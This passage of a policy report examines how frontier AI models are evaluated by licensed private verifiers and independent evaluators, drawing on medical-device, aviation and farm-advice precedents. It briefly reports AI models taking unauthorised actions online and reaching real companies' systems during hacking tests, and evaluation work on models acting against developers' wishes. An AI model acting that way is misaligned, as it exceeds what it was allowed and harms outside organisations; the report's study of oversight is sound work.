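If the reward is $5 million and the extra cost is still $1 million, the government needs more than a 20% chance of catching a superficial auditor. The incentive to audit thoroughly remains when good auditing succeeds. Good auditors keep their reward even if they catch nothing, and companies take more risks under weak auditors, which leaves problems for the government to find.

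The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences follows nearly the same principle. An IVO keeps its licence unless models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards that it failed to flag. Unlike the recommendation, though, the bill would let a developer choose the IVO and presumably pay it, so a strict IVO might keep its licence but lose its clients.

The result also depends on assumptions that are hard to check, and it comes from a mathematical model rather than from observing real auditors. In practice, *q* depends on whether a government can discover a missed danger before it causes an accident, which requires technical staff of its own. On its 2026 budget of about $15 million, CAISI could probably re-examine only a few assessments a year.

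### Breast implants and the inspectors who gave notice

EU regulation of medical devices is a close precedent for licensed private evaluators. Before selling a higher-risk device in the EU, a manufacturer must get a certificate from a "notified body", which is usually a private company that a national government has authorised. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants under this system for years. It secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than those of other brands. French health officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, and the company's founder later went to prison.

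PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, one of the German inspection organisations that grew out of the steam-boiler associations. It visited PIP several times but gave advance notice, so staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. It mainly assessed the company's quality system and design documents. Comparing PIP's purchases of approved gel with its implant sales might have exposed the fraud.

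In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies did not have to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records unless they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. A French appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it was also a victim of PIP's deception.

This case alone does not show that the fee caused the failure, since a publicly funded inspector who gave notice could also have missed the fraud. More direct evidence suggests that some notified bodies competed for business by being lenient. *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (Cohen, 2012, *BMJ*) describes how undercover reporters approached notified bodies with a fictitious hip implant whose design resembled products with known safety problems. They found at least one body prepared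 to approve it. Because the reporters were looking for a lenient body, their investigation does not show how common leniency was.

An AI developer could deceive an evaluator much as PIP did, for example by providing a safer version of a model than the one its staff use. The evaluator would need to inspect internal systems at short notice and confirm which model it was testing. The FRONTIER Act would entitle IVOs to access the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. Illinois guarantees its auditors only the necessary "materials", which a developer might interpret as documents alone.

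After the PIP scandal, the EU required surprise inspections of manufacturers and examined notified bodies much more strictly. Many bodies gave up or failed to qualify. Only about 20 had approval when the new rules took effect in May 2021, compared with more than 50 under the old ones. Manufacturers faced long queues, and in 2023 the EU gave many of them until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates for older devices. Very few organisations have experience evaluating AI, so strict licensing could easily cause the same shortage.

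### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated certification work to private individuals and companies for decades because it could never employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. American commercial flying became very safe during this time, so delegation can coexist with high standards, at least when the regulator understands the technology well.

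When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, its own employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found that Boeing had evidence of the danger years earlier. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and he described the result as catastrophic. Several employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the test but did not tell the agency, and the rules apparently did not require them to.

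The committee also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of these representatives reported undue pressure. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification unit, while the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50. The FAA had legal authority over Boeing but knew too little about the software changes to use that authority well.

IVOs would be more independent than Boeing's representatives because they would not be on the developer's staff. But overseeing them would be harder, because the Commerce Department would lack the detailed design rules and decades of accident investigations that the FAA had. If it depended on IVOs to explain what the models could do, it might be unable to recognise a bad assessment.

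In 2020, Congress gave the FAA a role in approving the individuals who certify aircraft on its behalf and introduced penalties for interfering with their work. As a related protection, the FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to tell the Under Secretary within seven days, without being asked, if new information undermines its earlier conclusion. A similar duty might have led Boeing's representatives to report the simulator test.

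### Speed, price and leniency

Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, makes the main practical case for IVOs. It argues that lawmakers cannot write perfect rules for a technology that changes so quickly, and that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. Private organisations can also pay salaries that governments cannot match. If developers paid the IVOs, the state would need to fund only supervision, though it would need to provide enough money to supervise them well.

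The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that developers will avoid IVOs that are slow, incompetent or expensive. They probably will, but a thorough assessment also takes longer and costs more, so a developer in a hurry could reject a careful IVO for the same reasons as a bad one. Competition will improve quality only if IVOs risk a penalty for inadequate work, and under the FRONTIER Act that penalty is mainly the loss of their licence.

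A government may hesitate to use that power when there are few IVOs. Suppose six very large developers shared three IVOs equally. Revoking one licence would leave two developers without a verifier, and each remaining IVO's workload would rise by half if it took on one of them. The government would therefore have a strong reason to tolerate poor work. Each IVO would also have a strong reason to please its clients, because losing one would halve its income.

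The FRONTIER Act makes some provision for a shortage of IVOs. Developers would not have to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity for the work, so the duty would never begin if no organisation qualified. IVOs could also subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole, so a biosecurity group such as SecureBio could contribute its expertise without applying for a licence to assess an entire company. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number of IVOs and their independence.

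Developers could also influence what counts as a good assessment. California must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers' knowledge would be useful, but they could steer the state towards tests their employers expect to pass. Under the FRONTIER Act, each IVO would propose its own methods, so a developer that chose its IVO would also be choosing the test. The Under Secretary would need to set a demanding minimum for every IVO to prevent that choice from lowering the standard.

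Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. This power could make IVOs much more credible if the government used it routinely. If the department picked a second IVO to repeat a randomly chosen share of assessments, the scheme would have something like the re-checks in Gujarat, and developers could still pay for both assessments.

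## How can public, commercial and nonprofit evaluators coordinate?

By the end of 2026, evaluators had begun to agree on working conditions and test methods, but they still had no good way to decide who should test what. They also lacked clear rules for sharing confidential findings and for deciding who pays when a test harms an outsider. A public coordinator, a voluntary forum or a broker could each solve part of the problem. None of them should try to eliminate duplicate testing, because repeating a test with a second team is often the only real check on the first team's results.

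### Overlaps, gaps and deadlines

OpenAI's embedded assessments show how evaluators' work can cluster around one kind of risk. Apollo, METR and Transluce have separate jobs there, but all three concern models that act against their developer's wishes. None of the four assessors is there to study biological weapons or the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users. OpenAI may cover those subjects in other ways, and SecureBio has tested the biology skills of OpenAI's models from outside. But nobody outside OpenAI decided how to divide the work.

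*An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* says the field's main coordination problems include a limited range of evaluators and poor allocation of effort. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most.

Overlap also takes time, which is scarce just before a release, as SecureBio's shortened test of OpenAI's Astra model showed. If three evaluators each needed 20 business days and took turns, testing would take 12 weeks. If they worked at the same time, it would take four weeks, but the developer would have to support three teams at once.

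Evaluators are sometimes not ready to test a new model. In June 2026, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) cites an Axios report that the delay was partly to let the government finish building its testing framework.

Evaluators can ease the rush by doing some of their work between releases. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess each company periodically, instead of one model at a time, and then combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. An evaluator that already knows a company's systems can spend the last days before a release examining what has changed.

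### Why two teams get different answers

In November 2024, the American and British institutes published a joint test of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the American institute's 40 public hacking challenges, the model solved 32.5%, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The British institute used a different set that included private challenges, and on its apprentice-level tasks the model scored 36%, compared with 29% for the best comparison model. Someone who read only the American result would conclude that a better hacker was already available, which the British result contradicts. The American gap was a single challenge, so it may be due to chance.

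Both institutes belong to a network of ten members that has tried to find out where such differences come from. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has run at least three joint exercises:

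- In November 2024, teams from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual ability and whether it invented facts when summarising a given text. Small differences in method, and in how teams had optimised the model to run efficiently, could change the results.
- For a second exercise in February 2025, Singapore led tests of two open models in ten languages, from English to Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm. So did the reliability of the AI "judge" that graded the answers, when teams compared it with human reviewers.
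- A third exercise, later in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The teams mainly studied how to run such tests and paid less attention to the scores.

These exercises exposed problems with testing methods, but they did not give governments a shared conclusion about whether a frontier model was safe. The language results also limit how far countries can rely on each other's tests, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. Kenya, for example, cannot simply adopt a British result.

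The network has moved from joint exercises towards written guidance. At a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, members reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations, according to NIST (2026). They completed their first best-practice document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. UK AISI expects agreement between the institutes to make evaluations easier to compare. Basic questions remain open, including what evaluators with limited money should test first and how much they should reveal about their methods. UK AISI adds the question of how flexible a standard report template should be.

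### Findings that evaluators cannot pass on

METR estimated in a November 2026 report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed so much of the evidence that another evaluator could not easily check the estimate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions but acknowledged this drawback in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR's own team disagreed about parts of the analysis, and this disagreement makes a second opinion more valuable.

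Confidentiality also slows warnings between companies. Suppose METR, which works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, finds a weakness in one company's system for monitoring AI agents and suspects that the other has it too. Its agreement with the first company might prevent it from warning the second. METR even keeps sensitive company information from most of its own researchers.

Software security offers a partial model for coordination. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. If the flaw affects several products, a coordinating centre can alert all the makers. At a 2024 workshop, Jonathan Spring of the US cybersecurity agency CISA argued that the handling of AI vulnerabilities should fit into this system, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations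 (Part 2)* (2024). The system would work well for a faulty safeguard but less well for evidence about how fast a company is advancing, since there is nothing to repair and no date after which the company would be happy to publish.

### The AI Evaluator Forum and AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organisations. Its chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, according to NPR, and was previously acting director of CAISI. Transluce's launch-event notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*, listed speakers from Transluce, RAND, AVERI, SecureBio and METR.

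The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Evaluators fill in its checklist and publish it with their results, so readers can see the conditions they worked under. The Forum names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters.

The standard's critics have focused on its rules about independence. The table lists four of these rules and the gaps that *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies.

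| Section of AEF-1 | Requirement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | A rival developer could have control |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest | The checklist can miss siblings, friends and donors' stakes in AI companies |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses any equity stake that a competitor holds in it | Disclosure does not rule out the arrangement |
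| 2.4(5) | The evaluator states whether its staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor | The question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |

The employment gap has already come up in practice. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was in talks about a job there, yet METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own report as the source for the job talks, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the checklist required. A less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks.

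AEF-1 leaves a gap when an evaluator's investor competes with the developer being assessed. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and a year later Goodfire became an embedded assessor at OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work. That seems reasonable for a small stake, but a stake big enough to influence the evaluator's decisions should disqualify the evaluator, because the investor could gain from a harsh report on its rival.

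Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could copy that period and add a question about job talks. Bak-Coleman does not show that any of these ties changed a finding, but readers can only judge a tie if they know about it. His other main complaint, that evaluators may soften a report to keep their access, is harder to fix with a disclosure form.

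### Testing once and sharing the result

A developer that has to satisfy several customers and governments would prefer to have its model tested once and show everyone the result. The 2025 agreement with Scale AI offered this, though the developer could choose not to share a bad result with the AI safety institutes.

In July 2026, NIST began a different scheme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data that the developers could not have used in training, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) explains that NIST uses the same data and measures for every model and publishes the results on the programme's website. Publication makes it harder for developers to show only their good scores, although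 those that expect to do badly can still decline to take part.

Shared testing is best suited to stable questions with clear answers. But everyone who relies on the same test will miss whatever it leaves out. If NIST's data left out a type of hacking, every model could look safe in that respect, and there would be no second test to reveal the error.

Evaluators could also share work by dividing it into stages. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), developers usually assess risk by first measuring a model's dangerous capabilities and then checking whether safeguards are adequate. One evaluator could establish that a model can help with a cyberattack, and others could start from that result and try to defeat the safeguards. This would save time, provided the first evaluator could share its evidence as well as its conclusion.

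### Security as a shared cost

In August 2026, METR published an account of two security incidents from earlier that year. In one of them, in March, an attacker found a researcher's poorly protected application on the internet and stole a key to public AI models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice partly because it often runs very large tests, and partly because it wasn't paying for the credits, so no bill or spending limit alerted it.

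In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally left unpublished data, including some from models that were not public, accessible from the internet. An independent researcher reported the problem and METR paid a reward. METR believes the attackers never got the data. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public website from its internal systems.

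Other evaluators have an interest in METR's security. If attackers stole secrets about an unreleased model from one evaluator, developers might restrict access for every evaluator. An evaluator that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on security, for the same reason that a developer spends too little on testing.

Evaluators could cut the cost of security by sharing a team. Suppose six evaluators each need to spend $500,000 a year on security, or $3 million in all. One expert team serving all six might cost $1.5 million a year. But a single break-in could then expose all six, so the team would need to keep each evaluator's data separate.

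Developers could reasonably pay for evaluators' security because the secrets being protected are mostly theirs, but they should not run it. Whoever monitors an evaluator's computers can see which files it opens and may learn what it suspects before the evaluation is finished. A pooled fund could hire the security team and keep the monitoring records from developers.

### When a test harms outsiders

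A model being tested for hacking ability may attack a real organisation, which is not a risk in tests of knowledge. In 2026, Google's and Meta's models reached the systems of real companies during tests that the contractor Irregular ran for the two developers. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* (2026) covered Meta's case in August.

Google's case involved three companies. Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that Google had known since July but disclosed the intrusions only after the newspaper asked. Google said public disclosure was unnecessary because its model did no harm and stopped as soon as it identified each company as real. However, other developers could have used an early warning to check their own tests.

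Security incidents can occur at public evaluators as well as at nonprofit and commercial contractors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* traces three incidents involving Claude models to a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment. It also describes a separate incident at AISI, in which a Claude model that had deliberately been given internet access for a test took unauthorised actions online. AISI reported that incident itself. METR has said that an initial scan of its evaluations found no sign of similar attacks.

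No court or regulator appears to have held Irregular, Google or Meta legally responsible for the intrusions. Their contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which of them agreed to pay for any damage.

Criminal law is poorly suited here because the main American hacking statute and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both require intent, and a tester who believed the model was confined to a simulation would probably have a defence. A victim could instead sue for negligence by showing that the developer or evaluator failed to take reasonable care and caused a loss. It is unclear how courts would apply that rule when a model breaks into a system without being instructed to.

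Reporting laws may not cover these cases either. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an intrusion that does little damage might not qualify.

A contract between a developer and an evaluator can divide the cost of damage from a test between them, but it cannot take away an outsider's right to sue. Suppose a test causes $5 million of damage to a software supplier, and the contract limits the evaluator's liability to its $300,000 fee. The supplier could still sue the evaluator for the full amount, but a small nonprofit evaluator might be unable to pay. The developer is usually richer and often supplies the model with its safeguards switched off, so it should normally carry insurance for the test. The evaluator should still bear some of the cost if its carelessness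 let the model escape the test environment, or it would have less reason to be careful.

Evaluators have long asked for another kind of legal protection, a safe harbour that can stop a developer from suing or banning a researcher who tests its model in good faith. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reported that speakers at the 2024 workshop called for "safe harbors" for outside evaluators. A safe harbour should not stop the software supplier from recovering its losses, because the supplier never agreed to the test. Contracts could at least require whoever discovers an intrusion to notify the victim within a fixed time, such as 72 hours.

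### A coordinator, a forum or a broker

A lead public coordinator would keep a list of serious risks, record who is testing each one, and use its own staff or contractors to test those not adequately covered. It could also receive confidential findings from several companies and warn all of them about a shared weakness without naming the source. The EU's AI Office already receives some of the information needed for this work under the Code of Practice.

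Coordinating through CAISI risks making every evaluator's work depend on one government's priorities. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, when the administration told it to. According to NIST, CAISI has said it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. That is normal for a government agency, but it would be awkward if CAISI coordinated tests of Chinese models. NIST also leads a consortium with six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation, but it has dropped the word "safety" from the consortium's name and now focuses the consortium on innovation and adoption.

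A voluntary forum can move faster. Evaluators wrote AEF-1 and began using it without waiting for a law, and members who run evaluations know which conditions matter. But a forum cannot make a developer accept its terms or stop a member from accepting worse ones. In September 2026, Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the Forum's letter asking for access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Two months later, Transluce agreed to a pilot at OpenAI with much less access. Transluce was open about the difference, and some access may well be better than none. If one evaluator refuses poor terms, though, the developer can approach another, so members would need to refuse together, which could raise antitrust questions in some countries.

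A broker would keep a record of each evaluator's skills, conflicts of interest and availability, and choose a suitable one when a developer or government needed a test. The proposed AI Assessment Fund would pay the evaluators itself, but other brokers could have the developer pay. The international consortium proposed in *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* would have both developers and evaluators as members, which could make access easier to arrange but would give developers some influence over who tests them.

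A broker takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer and can find smaller groups that the developer has never heard of. It adds little when only one or two organisations can do the evaluation, as in some areas of biology. If developers paid the broker a fee for each match and could switch to a rival broker, it would have a reason to recommend evaluators that developers like.

These models can work together, and a public body seems best placed to handle confidential warnings, a forum to write working conditions, and a broker to make appointments. Whoever coordinates will be tempted to treat every overlap as waste. Some of it is, but a second test can be worth its cost when the first might miss something serious. Let *π* be the chance that the model has a dangerous ability, *m₁* the chance that one test misses it, *m₂* the chance that two tests both miss it, *H* the harm that a miss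 would cause, and *c* the cost of the second test. The second test is worth doing if

*π* · (*m₁* − *m₂*) · *H* > *c*

Suppose two teams test a model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Each test misses the danger 20% of the time, and a miss would cause $100 million of harm. If the tests fail independently, both will miss the danger only 4% of the time. The second test therefore lowers the miss rate by 16 percentage points, which is worth 0.1 × 0.16 × $100 million, or $1.6 million. If the second team reuses the first team's questions and software, it will probably miss the same things, and its test could be worth almost nothing as a check on the method.

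Deliberate duplication therefore works best when the second team designs its own test and finishes it before seeing the first team's results. The Forum's letter asks developers to embed several organisations and let them report how their conclusions differ. Readers would then see where the experts disagree, which a single agreed report can hide.

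## How have governments, firms and charities shared the provision of farm and business advice?

Governments, firms and charities have all provided farm advice since the nineteenth century, so it has a much longer record than AI evaluation. In many countries the government still pays for most of the advice but lets others deliver some of it. Where farmers must pay the full price, those with small farms or little money tend to buy less.

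### Why states began to pay for advice

In 1847, during the potato famine, Lord Clarendon, head of the British administration in Ireland, arranged for travelling instructors to teach small farmers better methods. Landowners and charitable donors helped pay for the instructors. The United States set up a permanent national system in 1914, when Congress began sharing the cost of farm advisers with the states. The advisers worked through state universities, which kept them close to new research.

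The economic case for publicly funding advice depends on how easily the information spreads. In *Agricultural Extension*, Anderson and Feder (2004) write that general information, such as market news or a good cropping pattern, is close to a public good, whereas an adviser can easily charge for a fertiliser plan for one particular field. They would generally leave advice tied to a product to the private sector, and advice on shared forests, grazing land and water to cooperatives or voluntary groups. They think governments should pay for advice only where markets and voluntary groups fail badly, and should preferably hire private advisers to provide it.

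Most governments did far more than this. By the early 2000s the world had nearly a million extension workers, over 90% of them in developing countries, and most worked for the state. They were hard to supervise because harvests also depend on rain, prices and credit, so managers tracked budgets and staffing instead of results. Advisers tended to choose larger and better-equipped farms, and some spent their time promoting products for commission. Politicians had little reason to protect extension budgets because voters notice a new bridge more than better advice.

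Between 1975 and 1995, the World Bank promoted a stricter system called "training and visit" in more than 70 countries. Advisers visited selected "contact farmers" on a fixed two-week schedule and relied on them to teach their neighbours. The system cost 25% to 40% more than those it replaced. A study in the Indian state of Haryana found higher yields after three years, but studies in Pakistan and Kenya found no significant effect over a longer period. When the World Bank stopped paying, governments returned to their earlier, lower budgets and most of the new structures collapsed.

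Kenya also shows that evaluations of advice can mislead. Early studies there reported remarkably high returns, but a later one with better data found no measurable effect on farmers' productivity. Anderson and Feder cite a review of 289 studies of farm research and extension, in which the median rate of return on extension was 58%. They doubt that such figures are fully reliable, because good data are scarce and the effect of advice is hard to separate from everything else that affects a farm.

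### From state services to a mixture of providers

From the 1980s, many governments cut or sold their advisory services. Some had run short of money, while others thought commercial farmers should pay for advice as they paid for fertiliser. In 1995, for example, New Zealand sold its service to Wrightson, a company that also sold farm supplies.

The result in many countries was a "pluralistic" system, in which several kinds of organisation pay for advice and several kinds deliver it. *From "best practice" to "best fit"* (Birner, Davis and colleagues, 2006) sorts these organisations into the public sector, the private sector and a "third sector", which includes non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and farmers' associations. Organisations in any sector can pay for advice, deliver it or do both.

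The table shows how money and choice work in six common models.

| Model | Who pays | Who advises | Who chooses the adviser | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting | Government and foreign donors | Mostly private firms | Farmer groups and officials | Uganda |
| Vouchers | Government, sometimes with a contribution from the user | Any eligible provider | The user | Dutch small firms |
| User fees | The farmer | Consultants | The farmer | England and the Netherlands |
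| Levy with matching | Producers and government | Researchers and advisers | A corporation that spends the levy | Australia |
| Donor-funded NGO | Donors | NGO staff | The donor and the NGO | Gujarat |
| Advice with a sale | The farmer, through the product's price | The seller | The farmer, by choosing a shop | Pesticide dealers |

According to the 2009 version of the framework, *From best practice to best fit*, the best model depends on four things: government policy, the ability of potential providers, the type of farming and its access to markets, and the character of local communities. A country with prosperous dairy farmers and many consultants can probably charge for advice, but the same fees would fail in a remote region where families eat most of what they grow and the nearest consultant is a day away.

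This is sensible but hard to test, because a good or bad fit can explain almost any outcome afterwards. In *The private sector's role in agricultural extension systems*, Feder, Birner and Anderson (2011) more specifically recommend different providers for different groups of farmers, with public money and public advisers concentrated on smaller and less commercial farms. They call private involvement "no panacea" and say governments may need to oversee private advisers, especially when public money pays for them.

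### Contracted advisers in Uganda

Uganda's National Agricultural Advisory Services (NAADS) began in 2001. Farmers joined groups, and the groups in each sub-county chose three "enterprises" they wanted advice on, such as bananas, goats or beekeeping. The groups then worked with local coordinators to hire and supervise private firms. They could also get grants to set up demonstration sites, and use the proceeds as a revolving fund for members.

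Benin, Nkonya and colleagues report in *Returns to spending on agricultural extension* (2011) that the programme had spent about $60 million, in 2000 prices, by mid-2007. Foreign donors supplied nearly 80%, the central government 14%, local governments 4% and farmers 2%. The programme had signed about 1,622 contracts with private providers. It reported reaching 716,000 farmers, or a fifth of the country's farming households, so it spent about $84 per farmer.

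Benin and colleagues compared 719 households surveyed in both 2004 and 2007, matching participants with similar non-participants. They estimated that the programme had raised farm revenue per person for members of participating groups by 95% using one method and by 39% using another. Farmers who used the advisers without joining a group seemed to gain between 27% and 55%, though the lower estimate was not statistically significant. The estimated return on the programme's spending was between 8% and 49%.

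These ranges are wide partly because the sample contained only 76 group members. Farmers chose whether to join, so members may have been more ambitious farmers who would have earned more anyway. Because members could get grants as well as advice, the study cannot show what the advice alone achieved. The study disclosed that the NAADS secretariat paid for the fieldwork and employed one of the researchers.

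Women seem to have gained less than men. The estimated effect of taking part in any form was 35% to 48% in households headed by men. In households headed by women, it was 2% to 34% and not statistically significant. Benin and colleagues suggest this was partly because about 88% of Uganda's extension providers were men.

The programme also did little to improve soil fertility. Between the surveys, the share of group members using improved seeds rose from 28% to 67%, but the share using inorganic fertiliser fell from 12% to 10%. Farmers seeking help with this year's crop may not request advice on keeping their land fertile in the long term.

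Farmers had a say but not always control, because politicians sometimes interfered in the choice of enterprises. Anderson (2007) wrote in *Agricultural Advisory Services* that it was not yet clear whether contracting was worthwhile. In 2014, with the question still unsettled, the government moved advice back to public employees and gave soldiers a leading role in distributing seeds and other supplies.

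### Vouchers for advice

With a voucher, the government pays but the user picks the adviser, which should make advisers more attentive to their clients. Vouchers work only where users have several competent advisers to choose from and some way to compare them.

The best evidence is on small firms. In 2004, the Dutch government offered them vouchers worth up to €7,500 for research help from universities and other public institutes. More than 1,000 firms applied for the first 100 vouchers, so the government held a lottery. This let economists at CPB, the Dutch state's economic forecasting bureau, compare winners with similar firms that had lost. They estimated that of every ten vouchers, eight paid for projects that would not otherwise have happened, one paid for a project the firm would have bought anyway, and one went unused.

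This is a high success rate for a subsidy, but it measures how much advice firms bought, not how much the advice helped them. A later trial in Manchester, which also measured results, used a lottery to give small firms £4,000 vouchers for services such as design and marketing. The winners had to add at least £1,000 of their own. Six months after their projects ended, they had innovated more and increased their sales faster than the firms that missed out. After a year, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

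Farmers who are poor or new to formal advice may use vouchers less well than these firms did, because they have less basis for judging what an adviser is worth. One way to help, described by Anderson and Feder, is for a small group of farmers to hire an adviser together and share the cost. The group can agree on what it needs and dismiss an adviser who does not provide it.

### Fees in England and the Netherlands

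England had a free state advisory service from 1946. In 1987, the government began charging farmers for much of the advice from the service, by then called ADAS, but kept some of it free, including initial visits about conservation and pollution. In 1997, the government sold the commercial part of ADAS to its managers and moved official duties, such as advising ministers on land use, to a separate agency.

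We can't easily tell how charging affected farm incomes, because nobody compared farmers who had to pay with similar farmers who did not, and farming was changing in other ways at the same time. Large commercial farms could buy advice from ADAS or its competitors, and many did. A small farm faced much the same fee for a visit but had fewer acres to spread it over.

A farmer who pays a consultant usually wants a bigger crop or a lower bill, and has less reason to pay for advice that mainly helps other people, such as how to keep fertiliser out of a river that supplies a town downstream. In 2006, within a decade of selling its general advisory service, the government began Catchment Sensitive Farming, a free service that advised farmers in selected areas of England on water pollution. Official evaluations credited it with modest reductions in pollution, although these estimates came partly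 from computer models.

The Netherlands privatised its service more gradually. In the early 1990s the government made it an independent organisation, then cut its subsidy in stages while farmers paid a growing share. This gave advisers time to find clients, but also a reason to keep their knowledge to themselves. The Dutch researcher Cees Leeuwis argued in 2000 that treating knowledge as a product had made farmers and organisations less willing to exchange it freely. The old service had benefited because advisers could share what they had seen on different farms.

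### Levies in Australia

In Australia, producers of wool, grain, meat and many other products pay compulsory levies to rural research and development corporations. Since 1989, the federal government has generally matched what each corporation spends on eligible research, up to 0.5% of the value of the industry's output. Most of the money goes to research, but the corporations also pay for advice on how to use the results.

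The levy prevents free riding, and the system also gives producers a say. Wool growers vote on their levy every three years, so a corporation that neglects its members can lose levy income. In 2018 they voted to cut the levy by a quarter, from 2% to 1.5% of their wool income.

In 2010, the corporations' own council commissioned an evaluation of randomly chosen projects, which estimated average benefits of more than $10 for every dollar spent, over 25 years. Random selection prevented the council from showing only its successes, but estimates over such a long period depend heavily on assumptions about what farmers would have done without the projects.

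The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, accepted that the corporations had strengths but questioned the subsidy. In 2011 it concluded that much of the public money supported research that producers would have had good financial reasons to fund on their own. It recommended halving the cap on matching public funds and creating a new body to fund research of wider public benefit, but the government rejected both ideas.

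Because fish stocks belong to the public, the government gives the fisheries corporation a grant worth 0.5% of the industry's output without requiring matching funds. It also matches some of the industry's contributions. The unmatched grant can pay for work that benefits the public but that no fishing company would choose to fund.

### Donor-funded phone advice in Gujarat

In a national survey in India, fewer than 6% of the farming population reported getting information from public extension services. *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice* (Cole and Fernando, 2020) tested a cheaper way to reach farmers in Gujarat, a phone service called Avaaj Otalo run by an NGO, the Development Support Centre. Farmers received a weekly recorded message about weather, pests and crops, and could call a free hotline to leave questions for the service's agronomists. Grants from the American and Australian aid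 agencies funded the research.

The trial covered 1,200 households in 40 villages for two years. The researchers gave 400 households access to the phone service, gave another 400 the service plus one in-person session a year, and used the remaining 400 as a comparison group. Nearly 90% of the households with access called the hotline, and 40% asked a question. The busiest tenth of callers accounted for 70% of the time spent on incoming calls.

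Farmers with access followed more of the recommendations on cotton, their main crop, and spent about 8% more on seeds, irrigation and other inputs. But the effect on cotton practices was small, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. They found no systematic gain in yields or profits.

The trial could easily have missed a worthwhile gain, because it was only big enough to detect increases of about 11.5% or more in cotton yields, or 17.5% or more in profits. A review of six digital advice programmes found an average yield gain of about 4%. Cole and Fernando calculate that a gain of that size would be worth about $77 a year to a farmer in their study, after the extra spending on inputs. The service cost about $10 per farmer per year.

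At the end of the trial, the researchers offered farmers a nine-month subscription. Farmers would pay about $2 on average, but the subscription cost about $7 to provide. Around 85% accepted a price of 40 rupees ($0.67), but only 7% accepted 240 rupees ($4). Farmers who had already used the service would pay about 90 rupees, compared with 72 rupees in the comparison group, which suggests that people undervalue advice they have not tried.

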